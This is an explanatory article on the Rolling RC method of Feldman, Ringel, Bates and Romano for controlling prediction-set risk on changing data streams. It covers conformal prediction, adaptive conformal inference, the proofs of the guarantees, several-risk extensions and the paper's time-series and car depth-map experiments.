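# Stephen Bates and Coauthors on Risk Control in Online Learning

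## Prediction sets, risk and data that change over time

Rolling risk control (Rolling RC) is a statistical method for putting reliable error margins around a machine-learning model's predictions on a stream of data. At each step the model receives an input, and the system reports a prediction set, which is a set or interval of possible outcomes rather than a single guess. After the true outcome arrives, Rolling RC makes the next set slightly larger or smaller. Over a long run, the average error settles at a level the user chose in advance, regardless of what process generates the data or how abruptly that process changes.

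Shai Feldman, Liran Ringel, Stephen Bates and Yaniv Romano introduced the method in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in November 2023. Feldman, Ringel and Romano were at the Technion in Israel. The paper lists Bates at the University of California, Berkeley, where he had been a postdoctoral researcher, but he had become an assistant professor at MIT that September, according to the MIT School of Engineering's page *Stephen Bates*. He is now X-Window Consortium Professor and assistant professor in artificial intelligence and decision-making at MIT, according to MIT EECS's page *Stephen Bates*.

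Rolling RC combines two lines of earlier work, one on errors more complicated than a prediction set missing the true value and one on data that change over time. Both grew out of conformal prediction.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into prediction sets with a known error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook that Bates co-wrote, explains that the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, with an image classifier as the example. Suppose the user will tolerate a miscoverage of α = 0.1, meaning that one true label in ten may fall outside its set.

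1. Fit the classifier on training data. For any image it now outputs a probability for each class.
2. Take some labelled images that the classifier has never seen, say n = 500, and give each one a conformity score, a number that is high when the model is badly wrong. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 451st smallest of the 500. Call it q.
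4. For a new image, report every class whose score would be no higher than q, which means every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The chance that the resulting set contains the true class is at least 1 − α and, barring ties between scores, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In the example, that is between 90% and 90.2%. The guarantee holds even if the model is useless, but the sets then carry no information about the true class. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random collections of labels, just large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time.

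The proof ranks the new image's score among the 500 old ones. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in any order, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places, so it lands in one of the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, just over 90%. The calculation needs no other assumption about the data, but it fails when their order carries information.

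*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives an example of that failure. On the night of the 2020 US presidential election, *The Washington Post* used a conformal method to predict county vote totals as results came in. The counties would have been exchangeable if they had finished counting in random order. But large urban counties tend to report later than small rural ones, and the east coast reports before the west, so the counties already counted were not representative of those still to come. Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of the method and fed it the counties in order of time zone. With a fixed quantile, coverage fell well below the 90% target whenever the count crossed into a new zone.

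Those election forecasts were numbers rather than classes. The usual starting point for numbers is quantile regression, which trains a model to estimate, for each input, the value below which the outcome falls with a chosen probability τ. The training loss, called the pinball loss, is τ per unit of error when the estimate is too low and 1 − τ per unit when it is too high, so at τ = 0.95 an underestimate adds 19 times as much to the loss as an overestimate of the same size. An interval from the estimated 5th percentile to the estimated 95th should cover about 90% of outcomes, and the conformal step then moves both ends outward or inward by q to correct for the model's errors.

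### When a miss is the wrong error to count

Coverage is all or nothing, which suits tasks with one right answer but works badly for others. For example, a system might list the objects in a photograph, which may contain ten of them. A prediction set with nine of the ten counts as a miss, just as a set with none would. Requiring 90% coverage then means that the set must include every object in 90% of photographs, which will probably make the sets very long.

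A more natural measure is the share of true labels that the set leaves out. With Y for the true labels and C for the prediction set, it is

1 − |Y ∩ C| / |Y|,

where the bars count the members of a set. Nine labels out of ten give 0.1, and none out of ten gives 1. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) uses this measure, the false negative proportion, and notes that tumour segmentation has the same form: the "labels" are the pixels of a medical image that belong to the tumour. An outline that omits one tumour pixel in ten thousand is a miss under coverage, while its false negative proportion is 0.0001.

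Such a measure is called a loss, a number measuring how badly one prediction set failed on one outcome. Miscoverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. When the data are exchangeable, the risk is the expected loss on a new observation. Losses can also reflect how serious a mistake is. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) imagine a classifier of brain scans for which omitting "stroke" from the set gives a loss of 100 and omitting "normal" gives a loss of 0.1.

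Their method controls the risk for any loss that never increases as the prediction set grows. It uses a family of nested sets whose size is controlled by a single number, and computes the average loss on held-out data for each size. It then picks the smallest size at which this average is below the target by a safety margin. The true risk is then no higher than the target with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. The simplest margin, for losses between 0 and 1, is √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), where n is the number of held-out points. With 1,000 points and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.034, so a user who wants a risk of at most 0.1 needs an average held-out loss below 0.066. Bates and colleagues offer this margin only as an illustration and recommend tighter ones.

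All of this requires the held-out points to be independent draws from one distribution, and future points to come from that same distribution. The data used to train the model may come from a different one. Feldman and colleagues cite two further extensions to general losses, both co-authored by Bates, which have the same limitation. By 2021, then, a user could control almost any sensible error as long as the distribution of the data did not change over time.

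### Adaptive conformal inference

Several researchers had already tried to loosen the requirement on the data. Gibbs and Candès review two of these attempts. Both assume a single change, from one distribution at calibration to another at test time, so they are little help with a stream that drifts for years. One method reweights the calibration data. The user must know how much more or less likely each input has become, and the relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same. The other method makes the prediction sets conservative enough to withstand any shift up to a given size.

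Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference (ACI) for that case. (Emmanuel Candès was also Bates's doctoral adviser at Stanford, according to the MIT Jameel Clinic's page *Stephen Bates*.) Their starting observation is that after a shift the quantile for a nominal miscoverage of 10% may give a real miscoverage of, say, 20%, but some other nominal level, perhaps 4%, would give the 10% that the user wants. Nobody knows that level, and it moves. ACI tracks it by trial and error. Write α for the target, α(t) for the nominal level in use at step t, and err(t) for the result, which is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside. The update is

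α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where γ is a small fixed step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005.

With a target of α = 0.1, a miss lowers the nominal level by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, so the next set uses a higher quantile of the scores and is larger, other things being equal. A hit raises the level by 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, which makes the next set slightly smaller. One miss offsets nine hits, so the level holds steady only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

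The guarantee follows from a few lines of arithmetic with no probability in them. If α(t) drops below 0, ACI reports the set of all possible outcomes, a miss is impossible, and the level must rise. If α(t) goes above 1, the set is empty, a miss is certain, and the level must fall. Each step is shorter than γ, so the level can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Now add up the updates over T steps and rearrange:

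(average of err(t)) − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (Tγ).

The numerator on the right cannot be larger in size than max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ, because both levels are in the permitted range. Hence the gap between realised and target miscoverage is at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

For α(1) = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and T = 8,000, this bound is 0.905 / 40, or about 0.023. The miscoverage rate over those 8,000 steps must therefore be between roughly 7.7% and 12.3%, even if an adversary picks the data.

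That is a remarkable result for one line of code, but 8,000 steps is 32 years of daily stock prices, at 250 trading days a year. With the same settings the bound is 181/T, so it is 1 after 181 steps, which rules out nothing, and it takes 18,100 steps to fall to one percentage point. This is a worst-case bound, but Gibbs and Candès argue that nobody can do much better without assumptions about the starting level. In a simple model where the right nominal level is constant, the average gap is proportional to the error in the starting level and shrinks at the same 1/(Tγ) rate.

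A larger step size tightens the bound, to about 0.0024 over 8,000 steps at γ = 0.05. It also makes the nominal level fluctuate more, so the sets swing between too large and too small while the average looks fine. For data that drift slowly, Gibbs and Candès derive a step size proportional to the square root of how far the right level moves at each step. Users don't know that distance in practice, and Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels that still adapted to the shifts they saw.

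One of their two tests used daily stock prices. Each day a standard volatility model, refitted on the last 1,250 trading days, predicted the square of that day's return, and ACI put a 90% interval around the prediction. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and report that ACI performed well on all of them. The main text plots four stocks on which a fixed nominal level clearly failed, so the plots show how badly a fixed level can fail but not how often it does. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would by chance. ACI's good results depended on dividing the forecast error by the predicted volatility. When Gibbs and Candès used the raw size of the error instead, ACI's coverage strayed much further from 90%.

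### From coverage to general risk

ACI deals with changing data, but it controls only miscoverage. Feldman, Bates and Romano's first version, posted in May 2022 as *Conformalized Online Learning: Online Calibration Without a Holdout Set*, also controlled only coverage. The method, then called Rolling CI, aimed to remove the holdout set. Split conformal prediction takes its quantile from data that the model has not trained on, and ACI in its split form does the same. This is awkward on a stream because the newest observations, which reveal the most about how the world has changed, are the most useful for both training and calibration.

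*Risk Control for Online Learning Models* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022), a revision with a new title and a fourth author, changed the aim to controlling losses in general. The revision opens with a doctor who needs a range for a patient's future oxygen saturation, a single number for which coverage is a good measure. The published paper opens instead with a car that estimates the distance to every point in its camera's view. The outcome there is a whole image, so it makes more sense to control the share of pixels that fall outside their intervals.

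The published paper also explains why ACI cannot directly handle such a loss. ACI picks a quantile of conformity scores, and each score is the single threshold at which a set begins to include the true outcome, so it determines only whether the set includes that outcome. A set that contains seven of ten labels has partly failed, and in general there is no score whose quantile would control the size of that failure. Rolling RC therefore applies ACI's update directly to a number that controls the size of the sets, without using a quantile. Feldman and colleagues describe it as the first online calibration scheme that can control risks other than the frequency of coverage.

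Risk also has to mean something different here, since on a stream that may change at any moment there is no fixed distribution over which to take an expected loss. Feldman and colleagues define it as the average loss over a long run of time steps. If L(t) is the loss at step t and r is the target level that the user asks for, the requirement is that

(L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)) / T → r as T grows.

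## The update rule and why it works on any data stream

Rolling RC meets this requirement by adjusting a single number, the calibration parameter θ. A larger θ gives larger prediction sets. Rolling RC raises θ if the latest loss was above the target and lowers it if the loss was below.

### The algorithm

Before the stream starts, the user chooses the target r, a step size γ and a set-construction function f, which turns an input, a model and a value of θ into a prediction set. In the system that lists the objects in a photograph, the model assigns a probability to every possible label, and a simple f includes all labels with a probability of at least 0.5 − θ. Raising θ lowers this cutoff and lengthens the list. The loss is the share of the true labels that the list leaves out.

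1. Build the prediction set for the new input from f, the current θ(t) and the current model.
2. Observe the true outcome.
3. Compute the loss L(t).
4. Set θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ(L(t) − r).
5. Train the model on the new observation, for example with one gradient step.

The order of the steps matters. The method uses every observation for both calibration and training, which normally risks overfitting, but Feldman and colleagues point out that each loss comes from a model that had not yet seen the outcome. The fourth step takes almost no computation compared with running the model. The fifth is optional, and the guarantee is the same for a model that never changes.

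With r = 0.2, γ = 0.05 and θ(1) = 0, four photographs might go like this:

| Photograph | Loss | Change in θ | New θ | Next cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.015 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.010 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.020 | 0.480 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.010 | 0.010 | 0.490 |

The average loss is 0.25, which is 0.05 above the target. The four losses add up to 1.0, which is 0.2 more than the target total of 0.8, and the final θ is this excess multiplied by γ. The final θ would be the same if the four losses came in any other order.

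### ACI as a special case

ACI adjusts a nominal miscoverage level α(t), and a lower level gives larger sets. To recover it from Rolling RC, let θ(t) = −α(t), let the loss be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and let r = α. The fourth step becomes

−α(t+1) = −α(t) + γ(err(t) − α),

which is ACI's update with the signs reversed. The function f reports every candidate outcome whose conformity score is no higher than the (1 + θ) quantile of recent scores. At θ = 0 that is everything, and below θ = −1 it is nothing.

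Keeping ACI's quantiles and changing only the loss in the update would work badly for the car's depth map. Suppose the target is to miss 20% of pixels. A conformity score for a whole image is the smallest widening of the intervals that brings every pixel inside, so the worst pixel determines it. The 80th percentile of these scores gives intervals that contain every pixel in about 80% of images, and these will miss far fewer than 20% of pixels overall. The update would respond by moving to lower quantiles, but even the lowest recent score is wide enough for the worst pixel of the easiest image, which is probably still too wide. θ would then drop below −1, where the sets are empty and the loss is 1. The system would end up giving empty sets for about one frame in five and intervals that are far too wide for the rest. The average loss would be 0.2, as requested, but the intervals would be useless.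 Rolling RC can avoid this because θ can set the width of the intervals directly, so it can settle at a width that misses about 20% of the pixels.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of the published paper has three conditions.

- There are fixed numbers m and M such that, for every input and every model, f returns the full set of possible outcomes when θ is above M and the empty set when θ is below m.
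- Whatever the true outcome, the full set has a loss below r and the empty set has a loss above r.
- The loss always lies between −B and B, for some fixed number B.

The average loss then tends to r on any data stream. In the photograph example, m = −0.5, M = 0.5 and B = 1. The list of all labels has a loss of 0, and the empty list has a loss of 1, provided every photograph contains something.

The proof has the same two parts as ACI's. The first shows that θ stays bounded. Both L(t) and r lie between −B and B, so one update moves θ by at most 2γB. When θ is above M, the loss is below r, so the next update lowers θ. When θ is below m, the next update raises it. So if θ starts between m and M, it always stays between m − 2γB and M + 2γB.

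The second half adds up the updates from step 1 to step T. The intermediate values of θ cancel, and dividing by γT gives

average loss − r = (θ(T+1) − θ(1)) / (γT).

This is an exact equality. In the four-step example it reads 0.05 = 0.010 / (0.05 × 4). The numerator on the right stays within fixed limits while the denominator grows, so the gap shrinks to zero. At worst it is

(max{θ(1) − m, M − θ(1)} + 2γB) / (γT).

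For the photographs, this bound is 12/T, so after 1,000 of them the average loss must lie between 18.8% and 21.2%, even if someone picks the photographs to confuse the system.

Feldman and colleagues also give a simpler and looser bound, C/T. In the appendix C = (M − m + 4γB)/γ, while the main text leaves out the division by γ. The appendix is right, as an example shows for coverage with M − m = 1, γ = 0.005, a 10% miscoverage target and θ starting at m. If an adversary puts every outcome outside its set, θ rises by only 0.0045 a step, so the first 222 outcomes can all be misses. The gap between the miscoverage rate and its target is then 0.9. The bound at that point is 0.92 with the appendix's C and 0.005 with the main text's.

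The same cancellation occurs beyond prediction sets. In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) prove the same identity for gradient descent with a fixed step size, with the slope of a loss function in place of Rolling RC's r − L(t). They show that the average slope tends to zero exactly when θ grows more slowly than T, so θ doesn't have to stay within fixed limits. For a single parameter and slopes of limited size, it is enough that every update beyond some distance from the origin points back towards the origin. That distance may also grow, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

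This identity requires a constant step size, because otherwise the losses would enter the sum with different weights. For coverage, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a bound that also allows step sizes η(t) that decrease over time, as long as they never increase. If the conformity scores lie between 0 and S, and the procedure adjusts the score threshold directly, the coverage gap is at most (S + η(1)) / (η(T)T). With η(t) = 1/√t, the bound shrinks like 1/√T, which is slower than the 1/T rate for a constant step.

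### Losses that do not fall as the sets grow

As with ACI, the proof doesn't use probability, so the result holds even if the data aren't exchangeable or the model is poor. Feldman and colleagues motivate the update by assuming that larger sets have lower loss, but the proof doesn't require this. The theorem only restricts what happens at the two extremes of θ.

In between, a loss that rises and falls can still cause trouble. Suppose the photograph system also incurs a loss for wrong labels, and when θ is above 1 it passes the photograph to a person, at a loss of 0. (A more general version of the theorem, also in the appendix, allows an output like this in place of the full set.) Let the loss fall to 0.1 at θ = 0.3, climb to 0.5 at θ = 0.6 and stay there until θ = 1. The target is 0.2, and the loss crosses it twice, say at θ = 0.2 on the way down and θ = 0.4 on the way up. From a little below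 0.4, the updates bring θ back towards 0.2. Above 0.4 the loss is too high, so θ rises, which keeps the loss above the target until θ reaches 1. It then hovers around 1, and the system hands over three photographs in five. The average loss is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, exactly on target, but θ = 0.2 would have met the target with no handovers.

For exchangeable data, losses that can rise as the parameter grows are much harder to control. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024) choose the parameter once, from held-out observations. They take the smallest value at which the held-out losses, plus one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss, average no more than the target. If the loss never rises as the parameter grows, the expected loss on the next observation is at most the target. They show that without this assumption, the expected loss can be almost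 as high as the worst possible loss.

In their counterexample, an unsafe value looks safe by chance. For example, there could be 100,000 candidate values, each with a true risk of 0.5, followed by one safe value with no loss, with 20 held-out observations and a target of 0.1. If the losses at different values are independent coin flips, at least one unsafe value will look good enough on the held-out data about 86% of the time. The procedure then selects an unsafe value, which makes the overall expected loss about 0.43.

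Two papers from 2026 examine what is needed to prevent this. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) assume independent draws from one distribution and a last candidate value whose true risk is no higher than the target. With k candidate values and n held-out observations, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most on the order of √(log k / n). For 100 candidates and a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the excess is 0.056 with 1,000 held-out observations and 0.018 with 10,000. They also construct cases where the excess is of this order, so a better proof could not remove it for this selection rule.

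Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead bounds the excess by the stability of the selection procedure, which measures how much the risk changes when one observation enters or leaves the held-out data. This bound can be much smaller. In one example, tumour segmentation with 500 held-out images, the loss is the share of flagged pixels that are not tumour, and the estimated excess is 0.00007. The paper's estimates come from resampling the held-out data, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof that the resampling is valid to future work.

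Rolling RC needs no such correction because it keeps receiving outcomes. If a value of θ looked good by luck, it soon produces high losses and the update moves away from it, whereas in the exchangeable setting the choice is final. However, the exchangeable results limit the expected loss on the next observation, while Theorem 3.1 limits only the average loss over past observations, and neither guarantee implies the other.

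### The size of the bound in the experiments

The appendix to the published paper concludes that the average loss is very close to the target even for the most erratic data, though how close depends on how far apart m and M are. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues ran calibration for 8,000 steps and set m = −9,999 and M = 9,999 as safeguards that they did not expect a reasonable model to reach. For the regression tasks they had scaled the data to unit variance, so if θ is not stretched, the upper safeguard lies 9,999 standard deviations out.

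They tuned γ for each experiment, but 0.05 is the example value in the paper. With θ(1) = 0 and B = 1, the worst-case gap is then

(9,999 + 0.1) / (0.05 × 8,000) ≈ 25.

Miscoverage cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. The looser C/T version gives 50. The tighter bound would take about 20 million steps to fall to one percentage point. Even with γ = 10, the largest value they tried, the bound after 8,000 steps is 0.125, which for a 90% target allows any coverage above 77.5%.

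This is more than slack in the proof. With γ = 0.05, an adversary who put every outcome outside its interval would raise θ by 0.045 per step. After 8,000 steps, θ would be 360, still far from the safeguard, and coverage would be zero.

Feldman and colleagues nevertheless report coverage of exactly 90%. The bound doesn't guarantee such accurate coverage, but the identity behind the bound explains it. The identity holds over any stretch of the data, so coverage within half a percentage point of the target over 4,000 steps means θ moved by at most 0.005 × 0.05 × 4,000 = 1 from start to end. θ presumably stayed in a narrow range because real outcomes do not fall hundreds of standard deviations from a reasonable forecast.

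This can be turned into a useful bound. The proof works whenever the loss is below r for all θ above M, even if the set doesn't contain everything. If no outcome ever falls more than 10 standard deviations outside the model's interval, and shrinking the interval by 10 at each end always empties it, then −10 and 10 can replace the safeguards, and the bound drops to 0.025. But this loses part of the theorem's appeal, which was that it required no assumptions about the data or the model.

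For regression, Feldman and colleagues suggest setting the limits at 100 times the range of the outcomes in the training data. If that range is eight standard deviations, M is 800 and the bound is 2, which is still too large to rule out any result. The guarantee is much tighter when θ is on a probability scale, as in ACI. For classification, Feldman and colleagues suggest limits of 0 and 1, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 0.003.

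### The F1 score

The abstract lists the F1 score among the risks the method can control. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported labels that are true, and recall, the share of true labels that the system reports, so it is high only when both are high. Feldman and colleagues do not write out a loss for it, and the obvious choice, 1 − F1, can violate the theorem's second condition.

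Suppose there are K possible labels and only one is true. The full set has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/K, so its F1 score is 2/(K + 1). With ten labels, the score is 0.18 and the loss is 0.82. The condition requires this loss to be below r, so K must be less than (1 + r)/(1 − r). A target of r = 0.2 would allow only one label, and even r = 0.5 would allow at most two.

If the condition fails, the argument that θ stays bounded no longer holds. As the set grows from empty, the loss first falls, because the set is more likely to include the true label, and later rises as wrong labels accumulate. With a good model, θ may settle in the range where the loss is still falling. But a run of hard photographs could push it into the range where the loss rises, and there a high loss enlarges the set, which raises the loss further. With ten labels, r = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, every set would eventually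 contain all ten labels, the average loss would approach 0.82, and θ would keep rising by about 0.031 per step without limit.

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem in *Conformal Risk Control* by using a different loss for question answering, where the prediction set is a list of candidate answers. They compare each candidate with each correct answer word by word, and the loss is 1 minus the best F1 score among all the pairs. If the correct answer is "Jesus Christ" and the list includes "Jesus", that pair has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its score is 2/3 and the loss is at most 1/3. Adding candidates cannot lower the best score, and the full set includes the correct answer, so its loss is 0. This loss satisfies the conditions of Theorem 3.1 for any target between 0 and 1, but it no longer penalises wrong answers in the list.

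## Designing the sets, controlling several risks, and the experiments

Theorem 3.1 fixes the long-run average loss for almost any set-construction function f, including functions that give sets too large to be useful. The choice of f determines how large the sets are and how soon they adjust when the data change. Much of the experimental work in the published paper compares different choices of f.

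### From θ to an interval

When the outcome is a single number, Feldman and colleagues start from a model that estimates two percentiles for each input, the 5th and the 95th if the target is 90% coverage. The prediction set is

[low(X) − φ(θ), high(X) + φ(θ)],

where low(X) and high(X) are the two estimates and the stretching function φ turns θ into a distance. A positive φ(θ) moves both ends outward and a negative one moves them inward. θ starts at 0, the right value for a model whose percentiles are exact. At any one step the adjustment is the same for every input, so only the model can make intervals wider for hard inputs than for easy ones.

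The simplest choice is φ(θ) = θ, but it can adapt slowly because the step size γ is fixed. Suppose γ = 0.05 and the outcomes jump to 10 units above the top of the model's interval and stay there. Each miss raises θ by 0.045, so the system misses 223 times in a row before the interval is wide enough, unless the model itself adapts sooner.

The exponential choice is φ(θ) = e^θ − 1 for positive θ and 1 − e^(−θ) for negative θ. It is close to the plain version near zero but changes faster the further θ is from zero. In the same example it needs 54 misses, because θ only has to reach 2.4. The drawback is that a stray miss at that point adds about 0.5 to each end of the interval, and each hit afterwards removes only about 0.06.

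Exponential stretching also tightens the practical version of the bound on the average loss, the version that replaces the safeguards with limits of 10 standard deviations. After 8,000 steps, the worst-case gap is about 0.006 instead of 0.025, because θ now ranges only between −2.4 and 2.4.

The third choice, error-adaptive stretching, also takes account of how badly the last interval failed. Let s(t) be the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the model's own interval, before any adjustment, counted as positive outside the interval and negative inside. Then φ(θ) = θ + λ(t), where

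λ(t) = clip(λ(t−1) + a · s(t−1) · exp(b · |L(t−1) − r|)).

Here a and b are positive constants that the user tunes, and "clip" keeps λ between two limits so that a single extreme outcome cannot inflate the intervals. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and a 10% miscoverage target, a miss that lands 0.4 beyond the model's interval adds 0.49 to λ, while θ rises by only 0.045 at γ = 0.05. A hit 0.4 inside the interval subtracts 0.22 from λ.

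The printed formula has a minus sign where the one above has a plus. With a minus, an outcome far outside the interval would make the next interval narrower, which is the opposite of the stated purpose, so the minus is probably a misprint. The coverage results don't show which sign is correct, because Theorem 3.1 holds with either, but the short streaks of misses in the experiments fit a plus sign better. The main text also adds λ to plain θ, whereas the appendix adds it to the exponentially stretched θ.

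θ doesn't have to be a distance. If the model can estimate every percentile, θ can instead select which two to report, so that the interval widens from, say, the 5th and 95th to the 2nd and 98th. For classification, Feldman and colleagues warn that a simple probability cutoff may cover some groups better than others. They recommend adding labels from the most probable downwards until their total probability passes a threshold that rises with θ. Their published experiments use neither of these designs.

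### Tests on five time series

The main tests use five public data sets: electricity consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, household appliance energy use, German wind power, French electricity prices and traffic on an American interstate. The model is an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, which takes the previous three observations and the current input. Feldman and colleagues trained it on the first 12,000 observations of each series, then kept training it online with calibration on. They tuned the settings on steps 12,001 to 16,000 and measured performance on steps 16,001 to 20,000, except for the appliance series, which ends at step 19,735. They targeted 90% coverage and ran each experiment with 20 random initialisations of the network.

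A method can reach its target coverage over a whole test period and still fail for long stretches. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2022), in *Conformalized Online Learning*, showed this with artificial data whose spread switched between small and large every 500 steps. Over the last 2,000 steps, a version of ACI covered 90.01% of outcomes and the early form of Rolling RC covered 89.95%. But only Rolling RC also stayed close to 90% both when the spread was small and when it was large.

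For real data, where nobody knows the true periods, the published paper uses the average length of a streak of misses. If 12 of 15 outcomes fall inside their intervals, coverage is 80%, but the average streak is 1.5 when the three misses are a single miss and a pair, and 3 when they come all in a row. A model with the true percentiles would miss independently with probability 0.1 at each step, so its average streak would be 1/0.9, or about 1.11. An average of exactly 1 is not ideal either, because it means a hit follows every miss. In a test on artificial data, the largest step size produced this pattern, with intervals that were too wide.

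Rolling RC reached 90% coverage with and without stretching. Error-adaptive stretching gave narrower intervals and streak lengths closer to 1.11 than plain θ did. But its coverage was about as uneven across days of the week as that of the other stretching functions, and the plain and exponential versions converged to the target faster.

The experiments compared Rolling RC with two baselines. The model's raw intervals, with no calibration, failed to reach 90% coverage. A variant of ACI that, like Rolling RC, trains and calibrates on the same observations did reach 90%, but its intervals were wider and its misses more clustered than those of Rolling RC with error-adaptive stretching. With the conformity score that Feldman and colleagues give as their example, the ACI variant, like Rolling RC, moves both ends of the model's interval by the same distance, so the comparison tests two ways of setting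 that distance. The ACI variant takes it from a quantile of recent scores, whereas Rolling RC computes it from θ.

The tuning may have favoured the winner. For each calibrated method, the procedure kept settings whose validation coverage was within half a percentage point of 90%, and among these it minimised

(1 + |average streak − 1.11|) × average width.

The paper then compares the methods on these same two measures, and error-adaptive stretching has four extra constants to tune against them. However, in the January 2023 preprint, Feldman and colleagues found that plain θ, which has no extra constants, also beat the ACI variant on both measures, over a longer test period and with a different tuning rule. So tuning is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. The 20 initialisations all use the same data, so they give little evidence of how far the result generalises beyond the five series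 tested, four of which are about energy.

### Controlling streaks of misses directly

With coverage as the target, misses still clustered more often than they would for an ideal model. Rolling RC can address this directly if the loss is the miscoverage counter, which counts consecutive misses and resets to 0 after each hit. A streak of three misses then adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the total loss, while three separate misses add 3.

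The target comes from the ideal model. If misses are independent and have probability α, the counter is at least 1 with probability α, at least 2 with probability α², and so on. Its average is

α + α² + α³ + … = α / (1 − α),

which is 1/9 for α = 0.1. The counter is never smaller than the ordinary miscoverage loss, so an average of 1/9 also guarantees coverage of at least 8/9, or 88.9%. Coverage will be higher if misses still cluster. If every streak were three long, for instance, an average counter of 1/9 would allow misses at only one step in 18, for a coverage of 94.4%.

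With the new loss, each consecutive miss raises θ by more than the last. Under ordinary miscoverage, every miss raises θ by 0.9γ. Under the counter, the first miss in a streak raises it by 0.89γ, the second by 1.89γ and the third by 2.89γ, while a hit lowers it by 0.11γ. When Feldman and colleagues repeated the time-series tests with this loss, the average counter fell to its target of 1/9 and coverage remained valid.

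Theorem 3.1 doesn't strictly apply to the counter, because the theorem requires a bounded loss and a streak can be any length. Capping the counter at a large number solves this, but the experiments used the uncapped version because its values stayed low in practice.

### Several risks at once

When a user wants to limit more than one kind of error, Rolling RC keeps a separate calibration parameter for each risk, with its own target and step size, and updates each parameter in the usual way from its own loss. The function f combines all the parameters into one prediction set.

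Theorem 3.2 gives a one-sided guarantee. Suppose f returns the full set whenever any of the parameters is above its upper limit, and the full set has a loss below every target. For risk i, the average loss over T steps is then at most

r_i + D_i / T,

where D_i is a constant that depends on the limit, the step size and the starting value. The proof is the upper half of the proof for a single risk, which stops a parameter from rising far past its limit. The lower half no longer works, because a very low parameter doesn't empty the set if another parameter keeps it large. Nothing then stops the low one from falling further, so its risk may stay well below the target.

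Theorem 3.3 restores the exact guarantee by also requiring that f return the empty set whenever any parameter is below its lower limit, and that the empty set have a loss above every target. These conditions conflict with those of Theorem 3.2 if one parameter is too high while another is too low, since f would have to return both the full set and the empty set. The exact result therefore holds only when this never happens. In an extreme case, the targets are 0% miscoverage and zero average width, which no method could achieve together.

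### Depth maps from a moving car

The experiment with several risks again uses the car's depth maps, this time with KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. Feldman and colleagues further trained LeReS, an existing depth-estimation network, on the first 6,000 frames. They began online training and calibration at frame 6,001 and tested on frames 8,001 to 10,000. They repeated the experiment 10 times.

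Each pixel's interval extends below its estimated depth by φ(θ) times the model's average overestimate at that point over the last five frames, and above it by φ(θ) times the average underestimate over the same frames. Since the car moves, the method first aligns the frames using optical flow, which tracks how points shift between images. Scaling the intervals this way worked better than using equal widths for all pixels, and also better than using a second neural network trained to predict the errors. The second network probably did worse partly because it had only 6,000 training frames, compared with over 300,000 for LeReS.

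The first target was for the intervals to miss the true value for 20% of the pixels in an image, averaged over frames, and Rolling RC met it. In an illustrative run, coverage was 80.00% and the average interval was 18.04 metres wide. Intervals that wide may be acceptable for distant buildings but would be of little use for the car in front, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two.

The system also failed too often at the centre of the image, where a driver would probably look first. A centre failure is a frame in which at most 60% of the pixels in the central 50-by-50 square are inside their intervals. When image miscoverage was the only target, 19% of frames were centre failures. Feldman and colleagues then added the share of centre failures as a second risk, with a target of 10%. To combine the two parameters, they computed φ(θ) for each and used the larger value for every pixel.

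| Controlled risks | Average image coverage | Frames with a centre failure |
|---|---|---|
| Image miscoverage only | 80% | 19% |
| Both risks | about 86% | 9.9% |

Both risks met their targets, but image coverage was about six points higher than required, which the one-sided guarantee allows. Wider intervals reduce both risks, and a width that brings centre failures down to 10% leaves only 14% of pixels uncovered. The target for uncovered pixels was 20%, so no single width meets both targets exactly. The central square is about 1% of a 448-by-448 image, but the system widened the intervals everywhere to reduce failures there. A separate width for the centre might have avoided most of the extra widening, though the experiment did not include one.

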